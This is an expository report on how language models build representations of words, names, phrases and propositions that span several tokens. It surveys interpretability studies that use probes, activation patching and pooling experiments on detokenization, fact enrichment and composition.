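# How language models represent propositions that span several tokens

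## Tokens, activations and propositions

Large language models are neural networks that predict text. They read text in pieces called tokens, many of which are fragments of words, and keep a separate vector (a long list of numbers) for each token. The sentence "The Space Needle is not in Paris." makes a claim that no single token expresses. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside neural networks, want to know how a model gets from the vectors for individual tokens to the whole claim, and whether it ever represents that claim in one place.

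### From text to vectors

A tokenizer, the program that cuts up the text, might split the example into nine tokens: "The", "Space", "Need", "le", "is", "not", "in", "Paris" and the full stop. The split between "Need" and "le" appears in an experiment in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023). Tokenizers favour common strings of letters over meaningful parts. For example, GPT-4's tokenizer splits "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics", according to Millière and Buckner's *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024).

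Current models mostly use a design called the transformer. It first swaps each token for a stored vector, the token's embedding, and adds information about the token's position. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write each layer's work as a sum. If h(i, l) is the vector at token i after layer l, then

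h(i, l) = h(i, l − 1) + a(i, l) + m(i, l)

Here a is the contribution of attention, and m is the contribution of a small feed-forward network, usually called an MLP (multilayer perceptron). The model adds both to the old vector, and the running total at each position is called the residual stream. In this report, an activation is the vector at one layer and one token position while the model processes a text.

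Attention moves information between positions. For the token "le", it computes a weight for every token within reach and adds a weighted mixture of their contents to the vector at "le". The MLP works on each position separately, so "Space" can affect the vector at "le" only through attention. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token. Training repeats this prediction many times and adjusts the network to reduce the error.

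*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives an invented example, much simpler than real circuits, of how attention heads and MLPs work together. To complete "Nobel Peace" with "Prize", an attention head (one of several attention units in a layer) copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace". A neuron in the next layer's MLP then responds to the combination of the two and raises the score of "Prize".

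### Why content gathers late

In most language models, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. *Sequence Repetition Enhances Token Embeddings and Improves Sequence Labeling* (2026) describes the attention weights as a lower-triangular matrix, in which every entry above the diagonal is zero. Each row corresponds to a token that receives information, and each column to a token that supplies it.

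The vector at "Space" is therefore identical whether the next word is "Needle", "Shuttle" or "Station". It may encode a prediction of that word, since the model is trained to predict what comes next, but it cannot encode the whole claim. The model can represent the full name at "le" at the earliest. At "not", it can represent the name and the negation, but not yet the place. "Paris" is the first token whose vector could represent the whole claim, but the sentence might still continue with "Texas", so the claim is settled only at the full stop. This is one reason researchers look for summary positions, which are tokens such as full stops and commas whose activations carry content from the words before them.

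Experiments on names support this. Meng and colleagues gave GPT-2 XL 1,000 factual prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", where the right continuation is "Seattle". Adding random noise to the embeddings of the name's tokens lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. They then restored one activation at a time to its value from the run without noise. Restoring only the layer 15 activation at the name's last token raised the probability by 8.7 points.

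The backward-only rule explains only part of this. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, repeated the experiment on models that fill in blanks anywhere in a text and attend in both directions. In such a model, "Space" could hold the full name. The effect still centred on the name's last token, both in Dream, which starts from the weights of an ordinary model, and in LLaDA, which was trained from scratch, but it was weaker and more spread out than in comparable one-way models. So the rule determines the earliest place where a name's content can form, but something else also causes that content to concentrate towards the end of the name.

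### What a proposition is

A proposition is what a declarative sentence expresses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositions* defines propositions as what different people can believe or doubt in common, and as the primary things that are true or false. A sentence is true or false only through the proposition it expresses.

Two sentences can express the same proposition, as "Snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" do, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structured Propositions* (1997). A single sentence can also express more than one proposition, since "It is raining" can be true when said in London and false when said in Madrid at the same moment.

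A proposition is more than a list of words. "Ann loves Ben" and "Ben loves Ann" contain the same three words, but either can be true while the other is false. On the structured view of propositions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates with a similar pair, both have the same constituents (two people and the relation of loving) but combine them differently. The main rival view identifies a proposition with the set of possible worlds, or ways things could have been, in which it is true. This view also distinguishes the two propositions about Ann and Ben, but it treats all necessary truths as the same proposition, including "1 + 1 = 2" and "there is no greatest natural number".

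The disagreement matters when experimenters decide what counts as a rewording. On a strict structured view, a proposition's structure resembles that of its sentence, so "Ben is loved by Ann" arguably expresses a different proposition from "Ann loves Ben". Experiments on language models generally treat the two sentences as expressing the same proposition, and so does this report.

Older methods of representing sentences averaged one fixed vector per word, which lost word order. Millière and Buckner point out that "a law book" and "a book law" then get identical representations. Attention improves on this by giving each word a vector that depends on its surroundings, which Grindrod (2024), in *Transformers, Contextualism, and Polysemy*, treats as central to how transformers process meaning. These vectors may still not record which role or attribute belongs to which entity, such as who loves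 whom. Recording this is called binding, and whether a model does it is an empirical question.

### Three tests

Every token leaves some trace in the activations, so a trace of the sentence is not enough. A good case that a model represents a proposition needs three results:

- An observer can decode the content from the model's activations.
- Changing those activations changes the model's behaviour in a way that fits the new content.
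- The representation stays much the same when the sentence is reworded ("Ben is loved by Ann") and differs when the roles are swapped ("Ben loves Ann").

The decoding and intervention tests follow the general account of representation in Yetman's *Representation in large language models* (2025). For Yetman, an internal state R represents a feature z if R carries information about z, the system can exploit that information, exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to z, and R plays a causal part in that behaviour. "Information" here is mathematical: I(R, z) = H(R) − H(R | z), the amount by which uncertainty about R falls once z is given. Carrying information is not enough on its own. A map of Toronto carries information about the ink at the factory that printed it, but people don't use that information to find their way, so in ordinary use the map does not represent the ink.

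The rewording test is needed because the other two conditions are not specific to propositions. A model could meet both just by recording that "not", "Needle" and "Paris" all occurred. Truth values do not distinguish the cases either, because "Paris is not in the Space Needle" is as true as the original.

A model can also represent a proposition without believing it. For example, it can process the claim that the Space Needle is in Paris without treating it as true. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) requires accuracy, coherence, uniformity across domains and use for something to count as a belief, and warns that many internal structures would approximately satisfy the coherence requirement.

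### Pooling, probes and patching

Pooling turns the activations of several tokens into one vector, usually by averaging them or by keeping only the last. In *Repetition Improves Language Model Embeddings*, Springer, Kotha and colleagues (2024) trace a weakness in each method to the backward-only rule. "The Space Needle is not in Paris." and "The Space Needle is not in Seattle." have identical activations at their first seven tokens, so their averages are nearly alike even though one statement is true and the other false. The last token's activation can draw on the whole text, but Springer and colleagues found that keeping only the last token worked poorly once they added a single random token at the end. They instead feed in the text twice and average over the second copy, where even the early tokens can draw on the whole first copy.

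A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property from activations. The experimenter records activations for many sentences, labels each sentence, trains the probe on some and tests it on the rest. In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021), the probe receives a vector for a proposition and one from the text, and classifies the proposition as true, false or unknown. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) cautions that a probe's success is hard to interpret. If every sentence with "not" in the training set happened to be true, a probe for truth could learn to detect "not" instead. A powerful probe may also compute something that the model itself never does, so Yetman recommends small ones. A probe's failure is weak evidence that the activations lack the property, since a different probe might have succeeded.

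Even a valid probe doesn't show whether the model uses the information the probe finds. In *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026), information about whether a statement was coherent increased through the layers and best predicted the model's verdict at layers 17 and 18. The paper acknowledges that such information may accompany the decision without helping to cause it.

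Activation patching addresses that gap by replacing an activation with one from another input. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, the experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" while overwriting one activation with its saved counterpart. If the prediction moves from Rome towards Paris, that activation carries something about the landmark, because only the landmark differs between the prompts. Copying an activation from an intact run into a corrupted one tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and copying the other way tests whether it is necessary. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) found that different ways of corrupting the input and measuring the effect could give conflicting results. Models also have backup components that compensate when a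 patch disables the usual one, which makes the usual one look less important than it is.

Yetman's main example of combining decoding with intervention is Othello-GPT, a small model trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. A probe could read from its activations whether each square was "mine", "yours" or "empty". When researchers added a vector that flipped a square from "yours" to "mine", the model's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board.

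Results for ordinary sentences have been less tidy. In *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025) applied the rewording test to four models, from BERT with 110 million parameters to Persimmon with 8 billion. They compared each of 94 sentences, such as "The lawyer saved the author", with its passive ("The author was saved by the lawyer") and its role-swapped version ("The author saved the lawyer"). In three of the models, they used the activation at the full stop as the sentence's vector. In BERT, they used the activation at a special token that serves the same purpose. In all four models, the swapped sentence was closer to the original than the passive was, whereas people who rated the same kinds of pairs judged the passive more similar.

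That comparison shows which differences dominate a vector, but a strong record of grammar could hide a weak record of roles. Denning and colleagues therefore also trained classifiers to find role information in any subset of the vector's units, using 1,200 sentences in twelve constructions and testing on constructions the classifier had not seen. The classifiers found little role information. Some of BERT's attention heads, however, tracked who did what to whom regardless of the grammar. The researchers could run that analysis only on BERT, the one model of the four with attention in both directions. The models are small and old by current standards, so the result is weak evidence about larger ones, but it shows that a model can work out roles in its attention without giving them much weight in the sentence's vector.

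### One vector or several

A model could represent a proposition in broadly three ways. The first is in a single vector, most likely at the full stop or the last word. The way models produce output gives this some support, because the next token depends directly on the final vector at the last position, and anything relevant to the prediction has to reach that vector.

However, the position that predicts the *next* token needs only the information relevant to that prediction. Later tokens can still attend to "le", "not" and "Paris". A model could therefore leave the parts of the claim at their own positions and combine them when a question requires it, without forming a vector for the whole claim. BERT's role-tracking heads fit this second answer fairly well, but they do not establish it.

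The third answer is that both happen. A model might combine a short, familiar claim into one representation at the full stop and leave a long or unusual one spread across its tokens. Or it might store the gist of a claim at the full stop and retrieve the details from earlier tokens.

These options reflect an older argument about neural networks. According to Millière and Buckner, critics have long held that networks either lack the discrete constituents that a language of thought would need or, if they behave as if they had them, merely implement a symbolic system. Defenders reply that vectors may combine parts into wholes in some other way. Millière and Buckner conclude that behavioural evidence alone is not enough to decide between these interpretations.

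Patching can distinguish a claim held in one vector from a claim whose parts are spread across tokens better than behaviour can. If one vector holds the claim, copying the activation at the full stop into a run on another sentence should transfer the whole claim and change the model's later answers to match. If the parts stay spread out, the same patch should do little, while patches at "le", "not" and "Paris" should each alter their own part. The direction of the patch matters because, when an answer depends on several parts at once, restoring only one of them in a corrupted run has no effect, and an experimenter could wrongly conclude that the part was irrelevant. Corrupting that part in an intact run would reveal its role. A probe on averaged activations cannot distinguish the two cases, because averaging has already combined the parts.

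## How word fragments are joined into words and names

A model must represent the Space Needle before it can represent a claim about it, but the tokenizer splits the name into "Space", "Need" and "le". Detokenization joins such fragments into one internal representation in two steps, both mainly in the early layers. First, attention carries information about the earlier fragments to the position of the last one. The MLP at that position then combines this information with the last fragment's own embedding. If this works, the vector at the last fragment resembles the one the model would have for the whole word.

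Models must also join the fragments of ordinary words such as "metaphysics", and tokenizers split text in many other languages into more tokens than English text. *Defragmenting Language Models* (Mehta, Subramani and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3's tokenizer uses about ten times as many tokens for a text in Odia, an Indian language, as for the same text in English.

### The inner lexicon

Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, tested whether a model distinguishes real words from meaningless strings of fragments. They took 10,000 English words of two to four tokens and made nonwords by shuffling the tokens, keeping endings such as "ing" at the end. A classifier labelled each item as a word or nonword by comparing its last-token activation in Llama2-7B with those of its four nearest neighbours. Accuracy was close to chance in the first few layers and peaked at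 89% at layer 13. At the second-to-last token of longer words, accuracy reached only 61%, so the classifier was probably detecting complete words and not just fragments that often occur together.

Kaplan and colleagues tested which word the model had formed by inserting the last token's activation in place of X in the prompt "Repeat this word twice: 1) X 2)". With activations from layers 5 to 7, the model wrote out the original word in up to 64% of cases, although it had never received such vectors as input during training. The researchers conclude that the model has an inner lexicon larger than its tokenizer's vocabulary.

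They could not decode 22.6% of the multi-token words from any layer. Those words may be missing from the lexicon, or the model may represent their meanings but be unable to spell them from a single vector, as the test requires.

The same study found signs of both steps. In two-token words, attention from the second token to the first was high in the first two or three layers and then fell by up to 90%. To test the MLPs, the researchers split words such as "eating" into "eat" and "ing" and deleted the MLP outputs that matched the whole word, which occurred in only about 5% of layers. The share of words they could recover then fell from 85% to 18%, while deleting random MLP outputs had little effect. When they split country names in two and asked the model for the capitals, the same kind of deletion lowered its accuracy from 88% to 41%, while random deletions lowered it to 74%.

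*Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) reports a side effect of joining tokens into words and names, called token erasure. The researchers trained linear probes to identify, from a single activation, the token at that position, one of the three before it or the one after. At the last token of a multi-token word or a name such as "Star Wars", the probes' accuracy on the current and preceding tokens dropped sharply in the early layers of Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b. It did not drop in this way at other kinds of token.

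Taken literally, "erasure" overstates the result. Kaplan and colleagues got the model to spell out many words from the vector at each word's last token, so the fragments must remain recoverable in some form. A likely explanation is that the vector comes to encode the word's identity, from which the model can work out the spelling, and no longer encodes the fragments in a form that a linear probe can read.

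Erasure is a clear pattern on average, but it detects individual words poorly. Feucht and colleagues also tried to use it to list a model's lexicon. They scored each stretch of text by how far the probes' confidence in the correct tokens fell between layers 1 and 9. Falls inside the stretch raised its score, and falls outside lowered it. From 500 Wikipedia articles they recovered about 1,800 sequences for Llama-2-7b, of which 44.9% were multi-token words or names, but they missed the great majority of the words and names in the text. For Llama-3-8b, only 5% of the recovered sequences were multi-token words or names, though the list also contained longer expressions such as "gold medalists".

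### Affinities in the weights

Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, looked for the attention step in the weights of GPT-2's smallest version, without running the model on any text. In the first layer, the input at position i is the token's embedding e(i) plus a learned vector p(i) for the position. Leaving aside normalization and bias terms, the attention score from token i to an earlier token j is

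(e(i) + p(i)) W (e(j) + p(j))

where W is a matrix of learned weights belonging to one attention head. Multiplying this out gives one term, e(i) W e(j), that depends only on the two tokens, and another, p(i) W p(j), that depends only on their positions. The position term, together with a bias that also depends on position, favours nearby tokens.

In one head, the token term was large for pairs that form words or names. For "iens", the highest-scoring of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens was "sap", as in "sapiens", and the next was "Al", as in "Aliens". For "Jackson", the top tokens included "Peter", "Jesse" and "Michael". So the first layer already favours tokens that are close and likely to belong together. Kamoda and colleagues point out that the weights do not show how the model avoids joining neighbouring tokens that are separate words.

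### What attention and the MLP each contribute

Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, separated the two steps with activation patching. They took 8,933 English words that Llama2-7B's tokenizer keeps whole and gave the model each word both as one token and artificially split, such as "ta" and "ble" for "table". They used the whole-word run as the standard for the split run and measured success by canonicity, the cosine similarity between the two runs' activations at layer 30 of 32. Canonicity is 1 when the activation vectors point in the same direction.

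Canonicity predicts the model's behaviour fairly well. Among the fifth of splits with the highest canonicity scores, the model's top prediction for the next token was the same as after the whole word in 78% of cases, against 24% in the lowest fifth. For example, "advanced" split into "ad" and "vanced" led to continuations such as "technology". Split into "advance" and "d", it led to "raft" and "iet", as if the last letter began "draft" or "diet".

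The experiment relies on pairs of splits in which one succeeds and the other fails:

- "po" + "or" succeeds (0.91) and "err" + "or" fails (0.48). The last fragment is the same, so the difference must reach it from the first fragment through attention.
- "fo" + "lder" succeeds (0.94) and "fo" + "od" fails (0.51). Attention can draw on the same first fragment in both, so the difference must come from how the model processes the last one.

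Busigin and Pinter copied activations from the successful run into the failed one and measured how far this moved the result towards the successful word. If the patch makes "err" + "or" look like "poor", it carries what the model needs to build "poor". A score of 0% means the patch had no effect, and 100% means the patched run resembles "poor" as closely as the successful split does.

In the "or" pairs, patching the attention output at layer 1 (the second layer, counting from zero) closed 53% of the gap, more than any other single component. In the "fo" pairs, the same patch closed 1%, while patching the layer 1 MLP's output closed 53%. In a control, patching attention between ordinary two-word sequences such as "the cat" and "a cat" closed only 6.2% of the gap, against 50.8% for split words on the same measure, so the effect is much stronger when there is a word to assemble.

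Attention carries only a small signal. Most of it comes from three of the layer's heads, whose output has a cosine similarity of only about 0.05 with the whole word's embedding. The signal depends on which fragment came first and is nearly the same whether or not the fragments are successfully joined. The MLP combines the fragments. When Busigin and Pinter set its output at the last fragment to zero, average canonicity fell from 0.95 to 0.78.

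They also scaled the MLP's output up and down, and canonicity changed smoothly, with no threshold. They read Kaplan and colleagues' account as saying that the model retrieves a stored word from a discrete dictionary. They argue that the smooth change rules this out, though it is not clear that it does.

Scaling a vector that the MLP retrieved all at once would also shift the result gradually. Kaplan and colleagues describe a "soft" lexicon that combines several vectors, so the two accounts are closer than they first appear.

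### Longer words and other models

Words split into more fragments take more layers to join, but not proportionally more. Busigin and Pinter compared pairs such as "ant" + "ic" + "ipa" + "tion" and "part" + "ic" + "ipa" + "tion", which differ only in the first fragment. Patching the last position closed 80% of the gap by layer 2 for words of two fragments, layer 5 for three and layer 6 for six.

The middle fragments act as relays. Corrupting the activation at one of them lowered canonicity at the last fragment, but only within a window of two or three layers. The window came about one layer later for each step along the word, as it would if the signal moved from fragment to fragment. Corrupting all the middle positions together lowered canonicity by up to 9% in three-token words and 21% in five-token words. In the longer words, the combined effect was larger than the sum of the effects of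 corrupting each position alone, so the relays partly compensate for one another.

Busigin and Pinter found the same division of labour in twelve models from eight families, with 410 million to 7.1 billion parameters. The number of layers varied with how each model encodes position. Rotary encoding, which most of the newer models in the set use, makes attention depend on the distance between tokens, as does ALiBi, which applies a penalty that grows with distance. Older models such as GPT-2 learn a separate vector for each absolute position. The table gives the first layer at which patching the last fragment closed 80% of the gap.

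| Position encoding | Models | Two fragments | Four fragments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotary | 6 | Layers 1–3 | Layers 5–6 |
| ALiBi | 1 | Layer 5 | Layer 17 |
| Learned absolute | 5 | Layers 5–10 | Layers 11–17 |

Model size does not explain the split, since the smallest rotary model, Pythia-410M, needed three layers to join two fragments, while OPT-6.7B, with learned positions, needed ten. Busigin and Pinter suggest that a head with access to distances can pick out the previous token in one step, whereas a model with learned positions must first work out which token that is, but they have not tested this. In the two larger GPT-2 models they studied, patching after layer 1 closed only 2.3% of the gap, so the affinities that the weight analysis found in GPT-2's first layer are probably just the start of the process.

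### Predicting success and failure

An early activation indicates whether the model will successfully join a word's fragments. Busigin and Pinter averaged the activations for the most successful fifth of splits and for the least successful fifth, and used the difference between the two averages as a probe. They scored it by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random success above a random failure (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). At layer 2 of Llama2-7B, it scored 0.94 on isolated words. A probe trained on words in Wikipedia sentences scored 0.97. Leaving out the middle three-fifths of cases made the task easier, so a tool for flagging failures in ordinary use would probably score lower.

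Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, tested a more extreme kind of fragmentation by splitting questions into single characters. The original tokens became decodable inside all three main models. Blocking attention among each token's characters in the first five layers made fewer tokens recoverable. Removing the recovered tokens' directions from early layers onwards lowered accuracy on the questions, while removing them only from late layers had little effect.

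The share of tokens a model recovers does not by itself predict how much accuracy it loses. On one set of science questions, Qwen2.5-7B recovered at most 53.8% of the tokens and lost 2.3 percentage points of accuracy, while Llama-3.2-3B recovered 69.9% and lost 35.8 points. Within a model family, however, stronger recovery in the early layers was associated with smaller losses.

Busigin and Pinter's method works only for words that also exist as single tokens, which excludes most rare words and names. Mehta and colleagues studied words that the tokenizer actually splits and found that models often build them in stages. With "Layla", which Qwen3 receives as "L", "ay" and "la", they could decode "Lay" at the second token after the first layer and the full name at the last token by the fifth layer. This fits the relay account, although decoding alone cannot show that the model uses "Lay" to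 build "Layla".

### How facts gather at a name

Many people are called Michael and many are called Jordan, so a fact about the basketball player Michael Jordan has to attach to the full name. The model first has both parts of the name at "Jordan", and facts about him become readable at that position. Researchers call this enrichment.

Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023), in *Fact Finding*, traced the process in Pythia 2.8B. They used 1,500 athletes and prompts such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", which the model had to complete with baseball, basketball or football. They describe three stages:

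1. Attention in layers 0 and 1 brings the tokens of the name together at its last position, roughly as a sum.
2. The MLPs in layers 2 to 6 turn that sum into a vector from which a linear probe can read the athlete's sport.
3. Attention heads in later layers copy the sport to the end of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction.

The second post in the series, also from Google DeepMind, reports the supporting experiments. The team built a probe from the weights of a single attention head in layer 16. Applied to the activation at the end of the name, it identified 98% of the sports, and it was already about 90% accurate at layer 6. Accuracy changed little when the team gave the model only the name, or when they removed the output of attention from layer 2 onwards. The last position therefore already held most of the necessary information from the rest of the name by then. The team included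 only athletes whose sport the model already predicted with more than 50% probability, so the figures describe how the model recalls facts it knows, not how many it knows.

How the MLPs look up the sport remained unclear. Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan both played basketball, but that is no reason to think someone named Michael Duncan would. The model therefore has to respond to the whole name rather than to each part separately. A single neuron could do this by acting as an AND gate. The third post in the series gives the formula ReLU(is_michael + is_jordan − 1), which is above zero only when both tokens are present.

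Nanda and colleagues found little correlation between the neurons that mattered for different facts. This is evidence against the idea that neurons of this kind supply everything the model knows about Jordan, because the same neurons would then matter for every fact about him. They also rejected a strict version of the hypothesis that the first MLPs give each name an arbitrary code and later MLPs look it up. Probes read the sport better with each layer, whereas under that hypothesis they should not be able to read it in the layers that produce the code. Nanda and colleagues recommend treating the early MLPs as a lookup table and studying the vectors it outputs, which they call multi-token embeddings.

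### Can one vector regenerate a name?

If the last token's vector represents the whole name, a model should be able to write the name from that vector alone. Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025), in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, tested this with a task they call entity mention reconstruction, using names from news text, which had a median length of three tokens. They took the activation at a name's last token, inserted it as an input to the same model and added one trained vector that prompts the model to write out the name.

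The best models, with up to 7 billion parameters, reproduced up to 65% of the names exactly but only 9% of random three-token sequences, so the vector holds much more information about a name than about an arbitrary string. A name's frequency in a large sample of training text mattered more than its length in tokens. The scoring was strict, counting "New York City" as a failure if the text had "NYC", and many errors were close in meaning to the right answer.

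When the model also had access to the original text, the best result rose to 93%. Morand and colleagues conclude that the last token does not, in general, store the whole name. Storing it is less necessary when the model can copy the name from the earlier tokens. *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* (2026) finds such copying mainly in the second half of the layers. This copying works reliably only if earlier layers have attended to the same position.

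Averaging the activations of all of a name's tokens made the name easier to reconstruct than using the last token alone, but it made related facts, such as the country a landmark is in, harder to extract. The last token therefore seems the better place to look for what a name refers to. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) describes one of the lenses that other researchers have since built to decode concepts spanning several tokens.

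### From a name to a claim

Detokenization and enrichment produce a representation of a word or name that can be part of a proposition, but not of the proposition itself. Because each token's vector depends only on that token and earlier ones, the vector at "Jordan" is identical in "Michael Jordan plays basketball" and "Michael Jordan has never played basketball". A probe that decodes "basketball" from that vector is therefore detecting information the model learned in training, not what either sentence claims.

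The later heads that retrieve such facts also act independently of the claim. Nanda and colleagues report that the heads that extract an athlete's sport do so even when the prompt is about something else. *Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) found that models complete prompts such as "The Colosseum is in the country of" by adding several independent contributions that together favour the right answer. A correct completion can therefore come from separate associations with parts of the prompt, without any single vector representing the whole fact.

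## Whether phrases and sentences have a meaning beyond their words

A model could have good vectors for "law" and "school" and still have none for "law school". Combining word meanings into the meaning of a phrase or sentence is called composition. The result depends on word order and grammar as well as the words themselves, so "school law" means something different from "law school". A phrase's vector is evidence of composition only if it contains information that an unordered list of the words does not.

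### Early tests on phrases

Yu and Ettinger (2020), in *Assessing Phrasal Representation and Composition in Transformers*, separated the meaning of a phrase from the meanings of its words by holding the words constant. They took 3,345 pairs of short phrases, mostly two words long, that people had rated for similarity on a scale from 0 to 1. They checked whether the cosine similarity between the phrases' vectors correlated with these ratings in five models, including BERT and RoBERTa. The correlation was strong when they averaged the activations of a phrase's tokens.

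Yu and Ettinger then kept only the 410 pairs in which one phrase reverses the word order of the other. People rated the similarity of "adult female" and "female adult" at 0.81, but that of "law school" and "school law" at 0.38. Because both phrases in each pair contain the same words, shared vocabulary cannot explain why some pairs are closer than others. The models' correlation with human ratings fell to roughly zero in many cases, and it stayed below 0.3 even when the phrases appeared in full sentences.

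Classifiers that had to recognise paraphrases showed the same weakness. They did very well on ordinary pairs, where paraphrases share more words than unrelated phrases do. Yu and Ettinger then made every pair share exactly half its words. For example, they paired "communication infrastructure" with its paraphrase "telecommunications infrastructure" and also with "data infrastructure", which is not a paraphrase. Accuracy dropped to slightly above the 50% expected from guessing, and adding sentence context raised the best result only to about 60%.

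The models did better at choosing between senses of a verb. Their vectors for "horse ran" were usually nearer to "gallop" than to "dissolve", and those for "color ran" were usually nearer to "dissolve". However, this test did not control for word associations, and "horse" is probably close to "gallop" whatever the verb.

Liu and Neubig (2022), in *Are Representations Built from the Ground Up?*, approached the question from the other side, by trying to predict a phrase's vector from the vectors of its two parts. If r(x) is the vector for a phrase x made up of parts a and b, their most successful formula was

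r(x) ≈ α₁ r(a) + α₂ r(b) + β

where α₁ and α₂ are learned numbers and β is a learned vector, all three the same for every phrase. They fitted it to 823,000 phrases in BERT, RoBERTa, DeBERTa and GPT-2. In most cases it predicted the phrase's vector better than plain addition did, and better than a small neural network. Vectors in these models all point in roughly similar directions, which makes any prediction look good, so the researchers also measured how much closer each prediction was to the right phrase than to a random one. The formula still came out best in most cases.

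In BERT, the weight was 12 for the left part and 20 for the right, so reversing two words changes the predicted vector only by changing each word's weight. A formula like this cannot represent that a law school is a kind of school while school law is a kind of law.

If predictability reflected composition, idioms should be harder to predict than ordinary phrases. Liu and Neubig had three people rate how far the meanings of 1,001 phrases follow from their parts. The phrases included half-familiar idioms, such as "sail under false colors", and ordinary phrases of the same grammatical form. The correlation between the ratings and the formula's accuracy never exceeded 0.19 across eight combinations of model and pooling method, and it was close to zero in five. RoBERTa's averaged vector for "noble gas" was closer to "noble" than to "gas".

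Both studies used models that are small by current standards and measured overall similarity between vectors, which can miss a weak trace of composed meaning.

### Pooling a phrase inside the model

*Where Do LLMs Compose Meaning?* (Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas, 2026) uses a method called Constituent-Aware Pooling, which replaces the activations of all the tokens in a word or phrase with one vector partway through the network. The remaining layers then run on the shortened sequence. If the model has already formed a stable unit for the phrase, this should reduce the model's performance only slightly.

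The researchers formed the single vector by averaging the activations, adding them, taking the largest value in each dimension or keeping only the last token's activation. An automatic parser identified the phrases. The three tasks were to name the word that fits a definition, give a synonym and give a more general term, such as "animal" for "cat". They scored each model only on items it had answered correctly before the intervention. For definitions, this was only 7% to 25% of the items, so the results describe the cases each model found easiest.

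For three depths in the network, the table gives the percentage of those correct answers that each model lost on the definition task after averaging. Aljaafari and colleagues left out phrase results for Gemma and Llama because pooling made their output unusable.

| Model | Words: 1% depth | Words: 25% | Words: 75% | Phrases: 1% depth | Phrases: 25% | Phrases: 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 4 | 3 | 2 | 94 | 88 | 79 |
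| GPT-2 large | 9 | 5 | 3 | 90 | 78 | 42 |
| Gemma-2B | 24 | 16 | 31 | – | – | – |
| Llama3-3B | 26 | 8 | 6 | – | – | – |
| Llama3-8B | 25 | 6 | 3 | – | – | – |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 8 | 4 | 3 | 91 | 77 | 58 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 11 | 4 | 3 | 96 | 85 | 65 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 12 | 9 | 4 | 94 | 90 | 75 |

Pooling words did much less damage than pooling phrases, partly because most words in the definitions were already single tokens. Word pooling shortened the text by only about 3% in GPT-2 and Qwen and 9–10% in Gemma and Llama. But in the synonym prompts, which are much shorter and depend on one word, averaging words at 1% or 25% depth eliminated more than 80% of every model's correct answers.

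The effect of keeping only each word's last token varied widely. At 25% depth on the definition task, Llama3-8B lost 95% of its correct answers and Gemma-2B lost 89%, but the GPT-2 and Qwen models lost only 15–23%. The Llama result is surprising because there is evidence that such models combine a word's tokens at its last token in the early layers. Later layers may still depend on the earlier tokens, as they seem to when copying names. The intervention may also disrupt something particular to Llama and Gemma.

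Aljaafari and colleagues conclude that composition is spread across the depth of the network rather than confined to any one layer. Their explanation draws on information theory. If two neighbouring tokens carried much the same information, merging them would lose little. But tokenizers tend to leave little redundancy between neighbours, and training rewards only the final prediction. Training should therefore favour models that keep tokens separate in the early layers and combine them later. The argument fits the decline in losses with depth, but the researchers did not measure the shared information directly.

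Another possible explanation is that pooling gives later layers input unlike any they received in training. To test this, the researchers ran controls on three models they had trained further on the definition task. At 25% depth, GPT-2 large kept 92% of its correct answers after word pooling but only 37% after random groups of tokens were pooled, so it performed much better when the pooled tokens belonged together. Rescaling the pooled vectors to their usual length made little difference in most conditions.

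The remaining control is harder to reconcile with their conclusion. When they repeated each pooled vector to restore the original number of positions, GPT-2 large kept only 10% of its correct answers, compared with 92% without the repetition. The researchers take this as a sign that models rely on details spread across individual tokens. But repeating a vector does not remove information, so the extra loss must come from the unusual form of the input. A large drop after pooling therefore does not by itself show that the pooled vector lacked the phrase's meaning.

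The controls covered only words, and the phrase results have a further problem. Averaging phrases at the last layer still made Qwen2.5-3B lose 62% of its correct answers, even though only the final position affects the prediction after that layer. Keeping each phrase's last token instead made it lose 2%. Most of the 62% loss probably came from mixing the final position with its neighbours, which is unrelated to how the model processed the definition.

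The phrase results show that these models cannot function normally with only one pooled vector per phrase, at least until late in the network. This is expected if the parts of a phrase stay at their own positions for later layers to use, but the results do not rule out a composed vector alongside them.

### Idioms

"Kick the bucket" means "die", which nobody could work out from "kick" and "bucket". If a model treats the phrase as similar to "die", it must have learned a meaning for the whole expression. Idioms are therefore the clearest case of a phrase whose representation goes beyond its words. They are weaker evidence of how a model handles new phrases, because it can memorise an idiom but has to compose the meaning of a phrase it has never seen.

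*Anatomy of an Idiom* (Gomes, 2025) studied eight English idioms in Gemma 2-2B. One test compared the last token's activations in "That was a piece of cake" and "That was easy". The baseline was a set of near-copies such as "That was a slice of cake", which have almost the same literal meaning but no figurative one. By layer 4, the idiom's cosine similarity to "That was easy" was about 0.6, while the near-copies stayed below about 0.45.

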